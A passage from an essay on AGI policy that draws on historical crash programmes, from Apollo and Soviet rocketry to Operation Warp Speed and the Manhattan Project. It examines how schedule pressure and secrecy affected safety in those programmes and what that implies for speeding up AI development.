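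All these estimated savings shrink if AGI might need a discovery that neither more chips nor AI researchers would bring forward. If a planner puts the chance of that at 30 per cent, an expected saving of six months falls to about four.

A government could also choose a smaller gain with less risk of disruption. It could leave the laboratories alone and use faster permits and grid connections to speed up the compute-limited half of the work by a quarter. If the speed-up began after six months of preparation, a three-year goal would be reached three months early. That is half the time saved by a merger that goes well, but six months sooner than with a merger that wastes a year.

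## What deadlines did to safety in earlier programmes

The earlier estimate was that merging the AI laboratories might bring a three-year goal forward by about six months if it went well. One safety problem that took half a year to fix would cancel that gain, so managers who had promised a date would have a strong reason to continue without fixing it. Managers of space, weapons and vaccine programmes have faced the same choice between fixing a problem and meeting a deadline.

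### How a fixed date wears down safety

*Schedule pressure* is pressure to meet a deadline, which makes it harder to stop for a safety concern. Some of the best evidence of how it works comes from the space shuttle, which was not a crash programme but had a deadline its managers were afraid to miss. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

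The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that NASA committed in 2001 to launching a key section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support if it missed the date. By all accounts the date was realistic at first. Technical problems then used up the spare time, but NASA kept the date, and by late summer 2002 it had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

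Managers made up time by cutting some tests, doing more tasks in parallel and planning a third shift. Headquarters sent out a screen saver that counted down to the deadline. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) that there was no undue pressure, but workers in both the shuttle and station programmes disagreed, and the board agreed with the workers.

A safety warning disrupts a project more once the schedule has no slack left. An engineer who asks for a week's delay early on uses up a little slack. Later, the same request may delay every flight that follows, and one worker told the board investigating the loss of Columbia that a week's slip could grow into a couple of months. In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. Managers cleared the next flight before engineers had finished studying the problem, then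 let the study slip until after Columbia's launch. The board thought the space station deadline had probably influenced how managers handled the foam problem.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the final step the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept something their own rules forbid because nothing terrible has followed from it. The shuttle's designers had required that the tank shed no debris. Debris hit the shuttle on every flight anyway, and NASA came to regard it as a maintenance problem. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six flights before Columbia's last launch.

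Those six flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each loss of foam has a probability p of destroying the shuttle, the chance of six harmless losses in a row is (1 − p)⁶. If p is 39 per cent, that chance is still 5 per cent. So by the usual statistical standard, six harmless losses could not rule out a 39 per cent risk that the next would be fatal. In its briefing before the previous flight, NASA counted only three such losses, which could not rule out a risk of 63 per cent.

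Vaughan developed the idea while studying the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, which launched at 36°F (2°C). As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly risked lives. But she found from the records that people had followed NASA's procedures and had come to see damaged seals as an acceptable risk, because each repair seemed to work.

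Schedule pressure was only part of Vaughan's explanation. PSNet's 2005 summary of her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, lists two other causes. Knowledge was scattered among groups that tended not to share it, and people explained away unwelcome test results. A programme could therefore become unsafe even if it had no deadline and its managers were honest.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown in their capsule on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and spread quickly because the cabin contained a lot of combustible material. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove in normal conditions, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. The astronauts soon lost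 consciousness from the toxic gases. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to get the hatch off.

NASA had not classified the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, gives complacency as the only explanation. Earlier American capsules had used pure oxygen for years without a fire.

NASA had plenty of warning about the risk of a cabin fire. It had commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins. According to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, Frank Hendel, a scientist at the company that built the capsule, wrote in a 1964 journal article that pure oxygen was a fire hazard, especially during launch preparations. In autumn 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric told NASA's spacecraft manager not to rely on the record of the earlier capsules, because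 the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal.

The Apollo programme showed clear signs of haste, though not all of them are relevant to the fire. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* records that the capsule arrived with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and that engineers ordered 623 more after delivery. At 5.30 on the evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revisions to the procedure, but the board found that these did not contribute to the accident. Designers deliberately chose the slow hatch because they feared a quick-opening one might open by accident in space.

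The best evidence against the deadline is what James Webb, the head of NASA, told the Senate committee in November 1967. He said that some of the knowledge behind the redesign had been available before the fire, but that NASA could not have used it without a major change to the schedule. His example was removing combustible material from the capsule.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA strictly limited flammable material and developed a quick-opening hatch. It classified all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous and later used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. It also set up a flight safety office that did not report to the managers running the flights. Crewed flights resumed in October 1968, about 20 months after the fire, and NASA still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969.

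NASA still met its goal after a pause that long because other essential parts were not ready either. The Saturn V rocket first flew in November 1967 and the lunar lander in January 1968, both without crews. Engineers could rebuild the capsule while work on the rocket and lander continued. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 per cent. Stopping for safety delays a programme only if the interrupted work would otherwise have been among the last to finish, which managers may not know when they decide whether to stop.

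The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences wanted to keep the deadline, which it called essential to efficient management, but insisted that safety came first. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy added that NASA should be free to move the date.

NASA continued to take risks to meet its deadline. Its November 1967 schedule included a third uncrewed test of the Saturn V. Two engines shut down early on the second test, in April 1968. NASA identified the faults, dropped the third test and used the third rocket to send three astronauts around the Moon that December. The flight succeeded, but one success is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

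### The Nedelin explosion

In autumn 1960 the Soviet designer Mikhail Yangel and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the strategic missile forces, were preparing the first test of the R-16, a long-range nuclear missile. They hoped to launch it before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and eyewitness accounts.

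Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of seals and let corrosive propellant into the pipes leading to the engines. After that, the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days, and there was no procedure for draining it. The general in charge of the test range later said that superiors had refused a proposal to empty it and take it away.

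Technicians therefore replaced valves and carried out several tests at once on a fully fuelled missile. About 250 people were around it the next evening, and Nedelin was sitting in a chair less than 20 metres away. A switch that controlled the order of operations was in the wrong position. When the crew reset it, about half an hour before the planned launch, the second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below. Official records put the death toll at 92, while The Space Review gives 60 to 150.

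The dangerous shortcuts are well documented, but the pressure from Moscow is less so. Witnesses say that Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, possibly from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* cites the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, who said that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule. If so, the men in charge could have missed the anniversary without falling behind.

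The investigating commission blamed a flaw in the control system and managers who were too confident in the missile. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) suggests that political and cultural values had weakened the whole safety management system. The commission hoped to resume testing in November, but the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961, so the attempt to launch by the holiday delayed the programme by more than three months.

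### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft on 23 April 1967, after all three uncrewed test flights had failed. One capsule was lost during its return, one rocket exploded on the launch pad, and the third capsule came down in a lake with a hole burned in its heat shield. Komarov's spacecraft had serious faults in orbit, and mission managers brought it home early. Its parachutes failed and it hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

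The recorded conversations between Komarov and the ground, which The Space Review's *Fifty years later* examines, are calm throughout. In a popular story, though, he knew the flight was doomed and died screaming with rage at the engineers. People on the ground could not have heard any last words, according to Smithsonian magazine, because the radio antenna was in the lines of the main parachute, which never opened. Historians also doubt the version spread by the book *Starman* (2011), in which Komarov flew to save his friend Yuri Gagarin from having to go, according to Astronomy's *April 23, 1967*.

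The programme was under pressure, however. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the United States had completed ten Gemini missions. May Day and the 50th anniversary of the revolution were approaching. Vasily Mishin, who led the design bureau, complained in 1990 of officials who shouted at exhausted engineers to hurry, but denied that this had caused any mistakes. In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, blamed the Apollo fire on American haste and said the Soviets were in no such hurry.

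At least three senior people objected to the launch and were outvoted, but none of them foresaw the fault that killed Komarov. According to the investigators, air pressure inside the cabin squeezed the parachute's container, so the small parachute could not pull the main one out. The hole in the third test capsule had hidden the problem by letting the pressure equalise, and four drop tests had not revealed it either.

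Another uncrewed flight would therefore probably have revealed a danger that nobody had thought to warn about. The three earlier tests had taken place within ten weeks, so an extra one might have delayed the programme by a few months. After Komarov's death, no cosmonaut flew for 18 months. The delay could have been longer, since a second Soyuz was due to launch the day after Komarov's with three people aboard and, according to The Space Review, its parachute had the same fault.

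### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme to develop vaccines against COVID-19. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. According to BioCentury, no one had previously developed a vaccine against a new disease in less than four years. Americans received the first authorised doses on 14 December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

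Much of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel that companies normally do in sequence. Vaccine trials usually have three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to thousands, and a company studies the results of each before starting the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that every company that had reached the third phase had started it before finishing the first. One company cut its review between phases from about six months to three weeks. But all of these companies still collected early safety data from a small group before injecting thousands of people.

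Warp Speed also paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The untested doses stayed in storage, and the government would throw them away if a vaccine failed. Most of the extra risk was therefore financial, whereas Apollo 1 put a crew inside a spacecraft with unfinished engineering work.

The planners originally wanted eight vaccines, two of each of four types, according to an article by two of the programme's leaders quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. They ended up with six, and *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022) lists between $1.2 billion and $2.48 billion for each, or $10.9 billion in total. Regulators had authorised three by August 2021. The other three, which Americans could not yet use, had received almost $5 billion, nearly half of the money.

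The final trials remained large, with about 44,000 volunteers for Pfizer's vaccine and 30,000 for Moderna's. Independent boards checked the data at points fixed in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was not part of Warp Speed, had said that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective, and the first two vaccines were about 95 per cent effective.

The FDA did accept less safety data than usual. It authorised the first two vaccines after volunteers had been followed for a median of two months, compared with at least six for an ordinary licence, though most side effects appear within six weeks. It published the two-month rule in October 2020 over White House objections, and the rule made authorisation before the presidential election impossible. In an interview carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's chief scientist, recalled asking before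 he took the job whether there would be political interference.

Some side effects were too rare for the trials to detect, including severe allergic reactions, which occurred about 11 times per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine in early US data. A slower trial of the same size would have missed them too. If none of 20,000 vaccinated volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 150 per million.

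The programme missed its production target. Slaoui had forecast a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which was about ten times too high, and companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. The government accepted late deliveries rather than drop the checks to make up for the delay.

Warp Speed also had an easier problem than many crash programmes, because researchers had spent years on the methods behind these vaccines and a trial could show within months whether one worked. An outside regulator is less useful in a programme where nobody knows what to test for.

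### The Cutter incident

The polio vaccine of 1955 also had a huge trial, with about 1.8 million American children, and early production, with millions of doses ordered by a charity at its own risk before the results came in. On 12 April researchers announced that the vaccine worked. The government licensed it the same day, after its advisers had met for only a few hours. The summer polio season was close, and delay would have meant more paralysed children.

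Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. At Cutter Laboratories in California, clumps of material protected some of the virus from the formaldehyde, so some batches contained live virus. It paralysed about 200 people, including relatives and neighbours of vaccinated children, and killed ten.

During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory all tested each batch. After licensing, companies tested their own batches and did not have to report those that failed, while the government mainly reviewed their paperwork. Cutter had found live virus in several batches and discarded them without telling the government. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen monkeys become paralysed after receiving Cutter's vaccine, but her superiors did not act on her warning.

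The trial had shown that carefully checked vaccine was safe, but it could not show that every factory would make it equally well. The government withdrew Cutter's vaccine after two weeks and soon suspended the whole programme. It restarted vaccination in stages, with better filtering and stricter tests.

Warp Speed had a similar manufacturing failure. In early 2021 workers at a Baltimore factory contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from another company's vaccine. The rush to expand production caused serious errors in both programmes, but in 2021 nobody received the contaminated doses, because quality checks found the mistake and the FDA had not yet authorised the factory.

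### Two deaths at Los Alamos

If deadlines were the main cause of such accidents, safety should improve once the deadline passes. Two deaths at Los Alamos are a small test of this.

On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium and brought it closer to a chain reaction. He was working at night with no other scientist present, against the rules, when he dropped a brick onto the assembly. The plutonium gave off a burst of radiation that killed him 25 days later.

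The laboratory tightened its rules and required at least two people for such experiments. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues an experiment with the same ball of plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold apart the two halves of a reflecting shell. Slotin had done this many times, although Enrico Fermi had reportedly warned that it would kill him. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing these experiments by hand and built remote-controlled machines for them.

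The two accidents are evidence against a simple link between deadlines and danger. Neither experiment was needed to win a war, and Slotin could have postponed the demonstration with little disruption. The laboratory was preparing bombs for tests in the Pacific that summer, but that work was far less urgent than what it had done during the war.

The two accidents fit Vaughan's account much better. Scientists had grown used to handling plutonium this way during the war, and they carried on after the reason to hurry had gone. Schedule pressure may therefore create habits that outlast it, but these physicists might have taken the same risks in an unhurried laboratory, and two accidents are too few to show which explanation is right.

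### What larger studies find

Drug approvals provide some of the most direct statistical evidence on deadlines. A 1992 US law set target dates for the FDA's reviews of new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The odds that a drug was later withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group. But withdrawals are rare, so the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed some of the data.

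The effects seem smaller in ordinary workplaces. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied injury records from companies under pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The public-health blog The Pump Handle reports that the link was weaker where more workers belonged to unions. Among the companies that met or just beat their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8 per cent lower in states with high premiums for workers' injury insurance, which suggests that managers take fewer risks with safety when injuries cost them more.

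*The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012) combines many studies of stress at work and separates demands that people can treat as a challenge from those that get in their way. Hindrances were associated with more injuries and less attention to safety rules. Challenges had almost no association with injuries and only a small one with near-misses. Psychologists usually count time pressure as a challenge, which suggests that a deadline alone may do little harm.

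Managers' actions seem to matter more. In Beus's meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries*, workers' belief that management was committed to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries. But injuries also changed workers' opinions of their managers, which explains some of the association. In *Safety at Work*, Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann combined 203 samples covering more than 186,000 people. A supportive working environment was the resource most consistently linked to safety in every industry.

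Most of these studies count common injuries such as falls and cuts. A company can have very few such injuries and still be close to a disaster, so the results apply only loosely to spacecraft, nuclear weapons or AI.

### The problem with choosing disasters

We study Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and the Nedelin explosion because people died in them. Investigators of a disaster will nearly always find missed warnings and tired workers, but they don't examine the many hurried projects where the same things happened and nobody was hurt. The Manhattan Project skipped pilot plants and overlapped its most dangerous steps, yet its first bomb test worked. To measure the effect of deadlines, we would need accident rates for hurried and unhurried projects of similar difficulty, which nobody has compiled for large state programmes.

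Unhurried projects also have serious accidents. Within days of the Apollo fire, two airmen died in another pure-oxygen fire, in an Air Force test chamber in Texas that was not being used to prepare for a Moon landing. An accident on Apollo 13 nearly killed its crew in April 1970, nine months after NASA had met Kennedy's deadline.

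## What secrecy did to safety in earlier programmes

The Soviet government announced that Marshal Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and it did not admit until 1989 that a launch-pad explosion had killed him. For almost 30 years, most rocket engineers outside the programme could not learn from one of the worst accidents in their field.

Secrecy can make a programme more dangerous, as it did in nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Some workers did not know that the material they handled could kill them. Outside experts could not check the calculations on which everyone's safety depended. Nobody told people living nearby about the risks, so they could not object, protect themselves or claim compensation. But some secret work had a good safety record, so the harm must also depend on what a programme hides and from whom.

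### The uranium at Oak Ridge

General Groves organised the Manhattan Project around *compartmentalisation*, which meant telling workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks. He thought this sped up the work as well as protecting secrets, because people concentrated on their own jobs. Most of the people who separated uranium at Oak Ridge had no idea what it was for. The chemist Bill Wilcox could refer to uranium only by the codename "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006).

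The rule became dangerous when enriched uranium began to build up in the storerooms. Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction only if enough of it is close together, because otherwise too many neutrons escape. A few officials at Oak Ridge knew this, and thought they were safe as long as they never kept enough for a bomb in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons down, which makes each one much more likely to split another atom. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water, and the plant handled much of its uranium in solution.

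In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalls that his colleague Emilio Segrè wanted to visit Oak Ridge because the staff there kept measuring the enrichment wrongly. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and whether it wouldn't explode. The Army complained that he had upset the staff.

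Gleick's biography of Feynman, *Genius*, starts the story earlier, with a superintendent at the company that ran the plant writing to ask how to stop an accidental reaction. At least one manager there had therefore noticed the problem. Oppenheimer then sent Segrè to inspect the plant, and later Feynman, who found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè's guides had taken him into the same storeroom twice, so he had counted two batches there as if they were in separate rooms.

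Feynman went through dozens of rooms, noting where each drum stood and asking what would happen if a valve stuck or a supervisor was absent. Most of the remedies were simple, such as spacing containers further apart and adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons. In a few places he found the existing rules too cautious.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The plant's engineers then began doing their own calculations and designed a new building in which no single stuck valve could cause an accident.

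The explanation mattered because a list of rules could not cover every arrangement of uranium. Feynman, for instance, had found boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall. A worker who knew only how far apart to keep the boxes in one room would have had no reason to check the room next door.

Feynman says the plant would have blown up, which is probably an exaggeration. A chain reaction in a solution usually gives off a burst of radiation and heat that can kill people nearby but does not destroy the building. *Historical Perspective of Criticality Safety in the United States* (Paxton, 1980) lists eight such accidents in processing plants between 1958 and 1978, two of them fatal. In one of the eight, at Oak Ridge in June 1958, five workers received large doses. By then the industry understood the hazard well, and Paxton suspects that a lucky decade had made people less careful.

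Secrecy did not cause all the ignorance during the war either. Paxton points out that nobody had reliable data when engineers designed the big plants, because the crucial experiments needed enriched uranium or plutonium that did not yet exist. Even the experts made mistakes. *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history, describes a test in which physicists slowly let water into a container of enriched uranium. The chain reaction started sooner than they expected, and one man lost some of his hair.

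Some parts of Oak Ridge were also better informed than others. In *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, Callihan (1985) was confident that the designers of the separate gaseous diffusion plant had recognised the danger early and allowed for it as well as they could. In late 1945 Callihan began a research group there to find safe limits for uranium compounds, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*. After that, the site no longer had to rely on visitors from Los Alamos to notice hazards.

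Feynman's other experience of compartmentalisation contradicts Groves's claim that it made people work faster. The Army had sent young engineers to Los Alamos to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they completed nine problems in three months. Feynman credited much of the improvement to their new enthusiasm, although he had also reorganised the work so that the machines could handle several problems at once.

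### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the fire could spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who supervised much of the early bomb research. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's view that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than run that risk.

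Hans Bethe soon found flaws in Teller's argument, and Emil Konopinski studied the question in more detail. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on an online physics forum, Bethe said that Konopinski's work had settled the matter. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, after the Trinity test.

Their argument compares how fast fusing nitrogen heats the air with how fast electrons in the hot air lose energy as radiation, which mostly escapes. The fire can spread only if the heating is faster. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that almost every collision between them caused fusion. They made similarly pessimistic assumptions wherever else they were unsure.

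Even so, the losses were always greater than the gains. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to split more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if none of its energy went to waste. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The reviewers all worked for the project, because asking outsiders the question would have revealed that the United States was building an atomic bomb. The mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that a colleague asked him to check the arithmetic shortly before the test. He found it correct but could not tell whether the figures for the nuclear reactions were right. James Conant, one of the project's most senior officials, was a chemist and had to trust the physicists. During the Trinity test,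 the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The Manhattan Project physicists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, as more than 500 later atmospheric explosions confirmed. An outside panel might have added little in 1945, since many of the best nuclear physicists were already on the project and had their own lives at stake. But the same small community made serious mistakes. Nobody noticed the errors in Teller's 1946 hydrogen bomb calculations for four years. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

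The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. A calculation can hardly justify such confidence by itself, because it may contain a mistake. Let f be the chance of a serious flaw in the argument, p the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and q the chance of disaster if it is flawed. The total risk is

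(1 − f) × p + f × q

Suppose p is zero, f is one in a thousand and q is one in a hundred. The risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. If independent reviewers could find nine out of ten flaws, the risk would fall to one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, but in a case like this a second opinion can matter more than a more precise calculation by the same people.

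The government declassified the 1946 report in the 1970s, which let physicists argue about it in public 30 years after the test. Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, soon argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the bomb's makers had risked the planet. Bethe replied that there had never been any chance of disaster.

### Fallout from Trinity

The Trinity test on 16 July 1945 scattered radioactive dust over ranches and small towns in New Mexico. The project's doctors had planned for this, but one of them, James Nolan, later said that when he brought General Groves their safety plan, Groves accused him of wanting to give the newspapers a story. Groves eventually let the doctors send out monitors and keep soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate people.

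The monitors found the most intense fallout about 20 miles from the explosion. The next day they discovered a family living nearby, in a house that the Army's survey had missed. The doctors decided that the doses did not justify evacuating anyone. The Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Local people kept drinking rainwater from their roofs and milk from their cows, because nobody had warned them that either might be contaminated.

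Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, advised Groves to hold any future test at least 150 miles from where people lived. The government instead began testing in Nevada in 1951, less than half that distance from Las Vegas. One of its scientists, Reines, reviewed the evidence in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* to help decide whether the United States could test bombs at home without endangering lives and property, but the people at risk had no part in the decision.

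Some such estimates stayed secret for decades. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) tried to work out how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the whole planet's air. Officials did not complete the reviews that released it until 2024.

In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that Trinity's fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, though the figure is very uncertain. A 1990 law compensated people downwind of the Nevada tests but excluded those downwind of Trinity. Congress did not add them until July 2025, by which time most people who had been adults in 1945 had died.

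### The plutonium injections

Secrecy also allowed Manhattan Project doctors to experiment on patients. Between 1945 and 1947, they injected 18 people with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium, according to the *ACHRE Report*. The report came from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate decades of such research.

The doctors who injected patients with plutonium wanted to protect workers. If they knew how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium, they could test a worker's urine and estimate how much remained inside, as the Nuclear Museum explains. But they did not tell the patients what they were injecting, so the patients could not refuse. According to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, the doctors justified the experiments by saying the patients were dying, but some were not.

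In April 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, recommended keeping the experiments secret because publicity might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Goodman, who studied secret releases of radiation for the advisory committee, reports that the commission later gave its insurance branch a formal role in deciding which documents to declassify. The branch's job was to protect the commission and its officials from legal liability.

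In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over 12 of the injections. Only one of the 12 people was still alive. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation itself.

### The Green Run

On the night of 2 December 1949, the US government deliberately released radioactive gas from the Hanford plutonium plant. It wanted aircraft and ground crews to follow the cloud so that it could learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production from the air.

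Workers dissolved uranium fuel from Hanford's reactors to extract the plutonium. They normally let the fuel cool for about three months first, because it contains iodine-131, a radioactive gas, half of which decays every eight days. After three months, less than a thousandth is left. For the Green Run they used "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so about a quarter of the iodine remained.

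GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* puts the total release at almost 28,000 curies and confirms that the plant deliberately relaxed some safety procedures. A later analysis suggests that about 11,000 curies of this was iodine-131. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* (2023) says this was Hanford's largest single release and that the iodine settled on plants from northern Washington to southern Oregon. GAO found that contamination exceeded Hanford's own limits in some places.

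Iodine-131 is especially dangerous for children because it passes from grass into cows' milk, and the thyroid gland concentrates it. Families could have avoided much of this exposure by giving up fresh milk for a few weeks. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments stressed that the secrecy had prevented anyone from warning them, although the committee thought the health risk was probably negligible.

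Hanford's routine operations exposed people to far more radiation than the Green Run did. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, cites an official study that found the plant had released 450,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947. The Green Run released about 2 per cent as much. A large federal study later found no link between people's estimated doses from Hanford and thyroid disease, but it could not rule out small effects.

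The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments recounts that information about the Green Run came out in February 1986, when the Department of Energy gave activists 19,000 pages of documents. Goodman writes that the Army tested devices for spreading radioactive material in Utah between 1949 and 1952, and that the public did not learn of the tests until 1994. The main reason for the secrecy was to avoid alarming people, and Goodman found no sign of a national security motive. In 1995 the committee warned that a secret programme could still use national security exemptions to avoid a public review of its environmental effects.

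### Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

The worst secret accidents happened in the Soviet Union. On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, the country's first plutonium plant, after its cooling system failed. The plant's town did not appear on maps, so the accident was named after nearby Kyshtym. About a tenth of the tank's radioactivity drifted off the site and contaminated a strip of land some 300 kilometres long.

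The authorities moved about 1,000 people out of the nearest villages within ten days, and about 10,000 more over the next year and a half, without explaining why. Many of them had been eating contaminated food before they were moved. Official accounts record no immediate deaths, and estimates of later cancer deaths are very uncertain.

The CIA knew about the accident by 1960 but did not tell the public. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Western nuclear plants also stored hot liquid waste in tanks, so their engineers would have benefited from knowing how one had exploded.

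On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Ken Alibek, who was not there at the time but later became a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started without replacing it. At least 66 people died, nearly all of whom had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

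The government blamed contaminated meat and confiscated hospital records. Doctors at first mistook the illness for pneumonia, and it took more than a week for a pathologist to identify anthrax. Some people fell ill as late as six weeks after breathing in the spores. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them before they have symptoms, so an immediate warning would probably have saved lives. Instead, officials put some of their effort into seizing meat and killing stray dogs.

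| Event | Harm | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Run, 1949 | health risk probably negligible | 1986 | 37 years |
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | about 11,000 people moved, number of cancers disputed | 1989, by the Soviet government | 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979 | at least 66 deaths | 1992, by President Yeltsin | 13 years |

This list leaves out any accident that a government still keeps secret, so nobody can compare the accident rates of secret and open programmes with much confidence.

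### The Manhattan Project's own safety work

The Manhattan Project took many precautions. Barton Hacker's history *The Dragon's Tail* (1987) describes a health division that started work in Chicago in 1942, before the first reactor ran. Its doctors adopted a limit of 0.1 roentgen of radiation a day, which experts had set for X-ray workers in the 1930s. Workers wore film badges that recorded their exposure, and doctors regularly tested their blood. The doctors also limited how much plutonium a worker could have in the body, based on the harm that radium had done to women who painted luminous watch dials.

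Secrecy did not prevent any of this, because the doctors had clearance and knew what the workers were handling. Los Alamos doctors later followed 26 men who had absorbed plutonium there during the war. By the end of 1994 seven had died, whereas about 16 would have died at the rates for American white men of the same ages. This does not prove that plutonium was harmless, because people fit enough to work usually live longer than average.

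The doctors had limited authority, however. According to the Nuclear Museum, Warren said medicine came second to winning the war, and presented the research partly as a way to strengthen the government's legal position. Gleick describes laboratory workers who ignored or misread their radiation badges. Feynman proposed a safer version of one of the most dangerous experiments, but the laboratory had no time to carry it out.

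### Naval reactors

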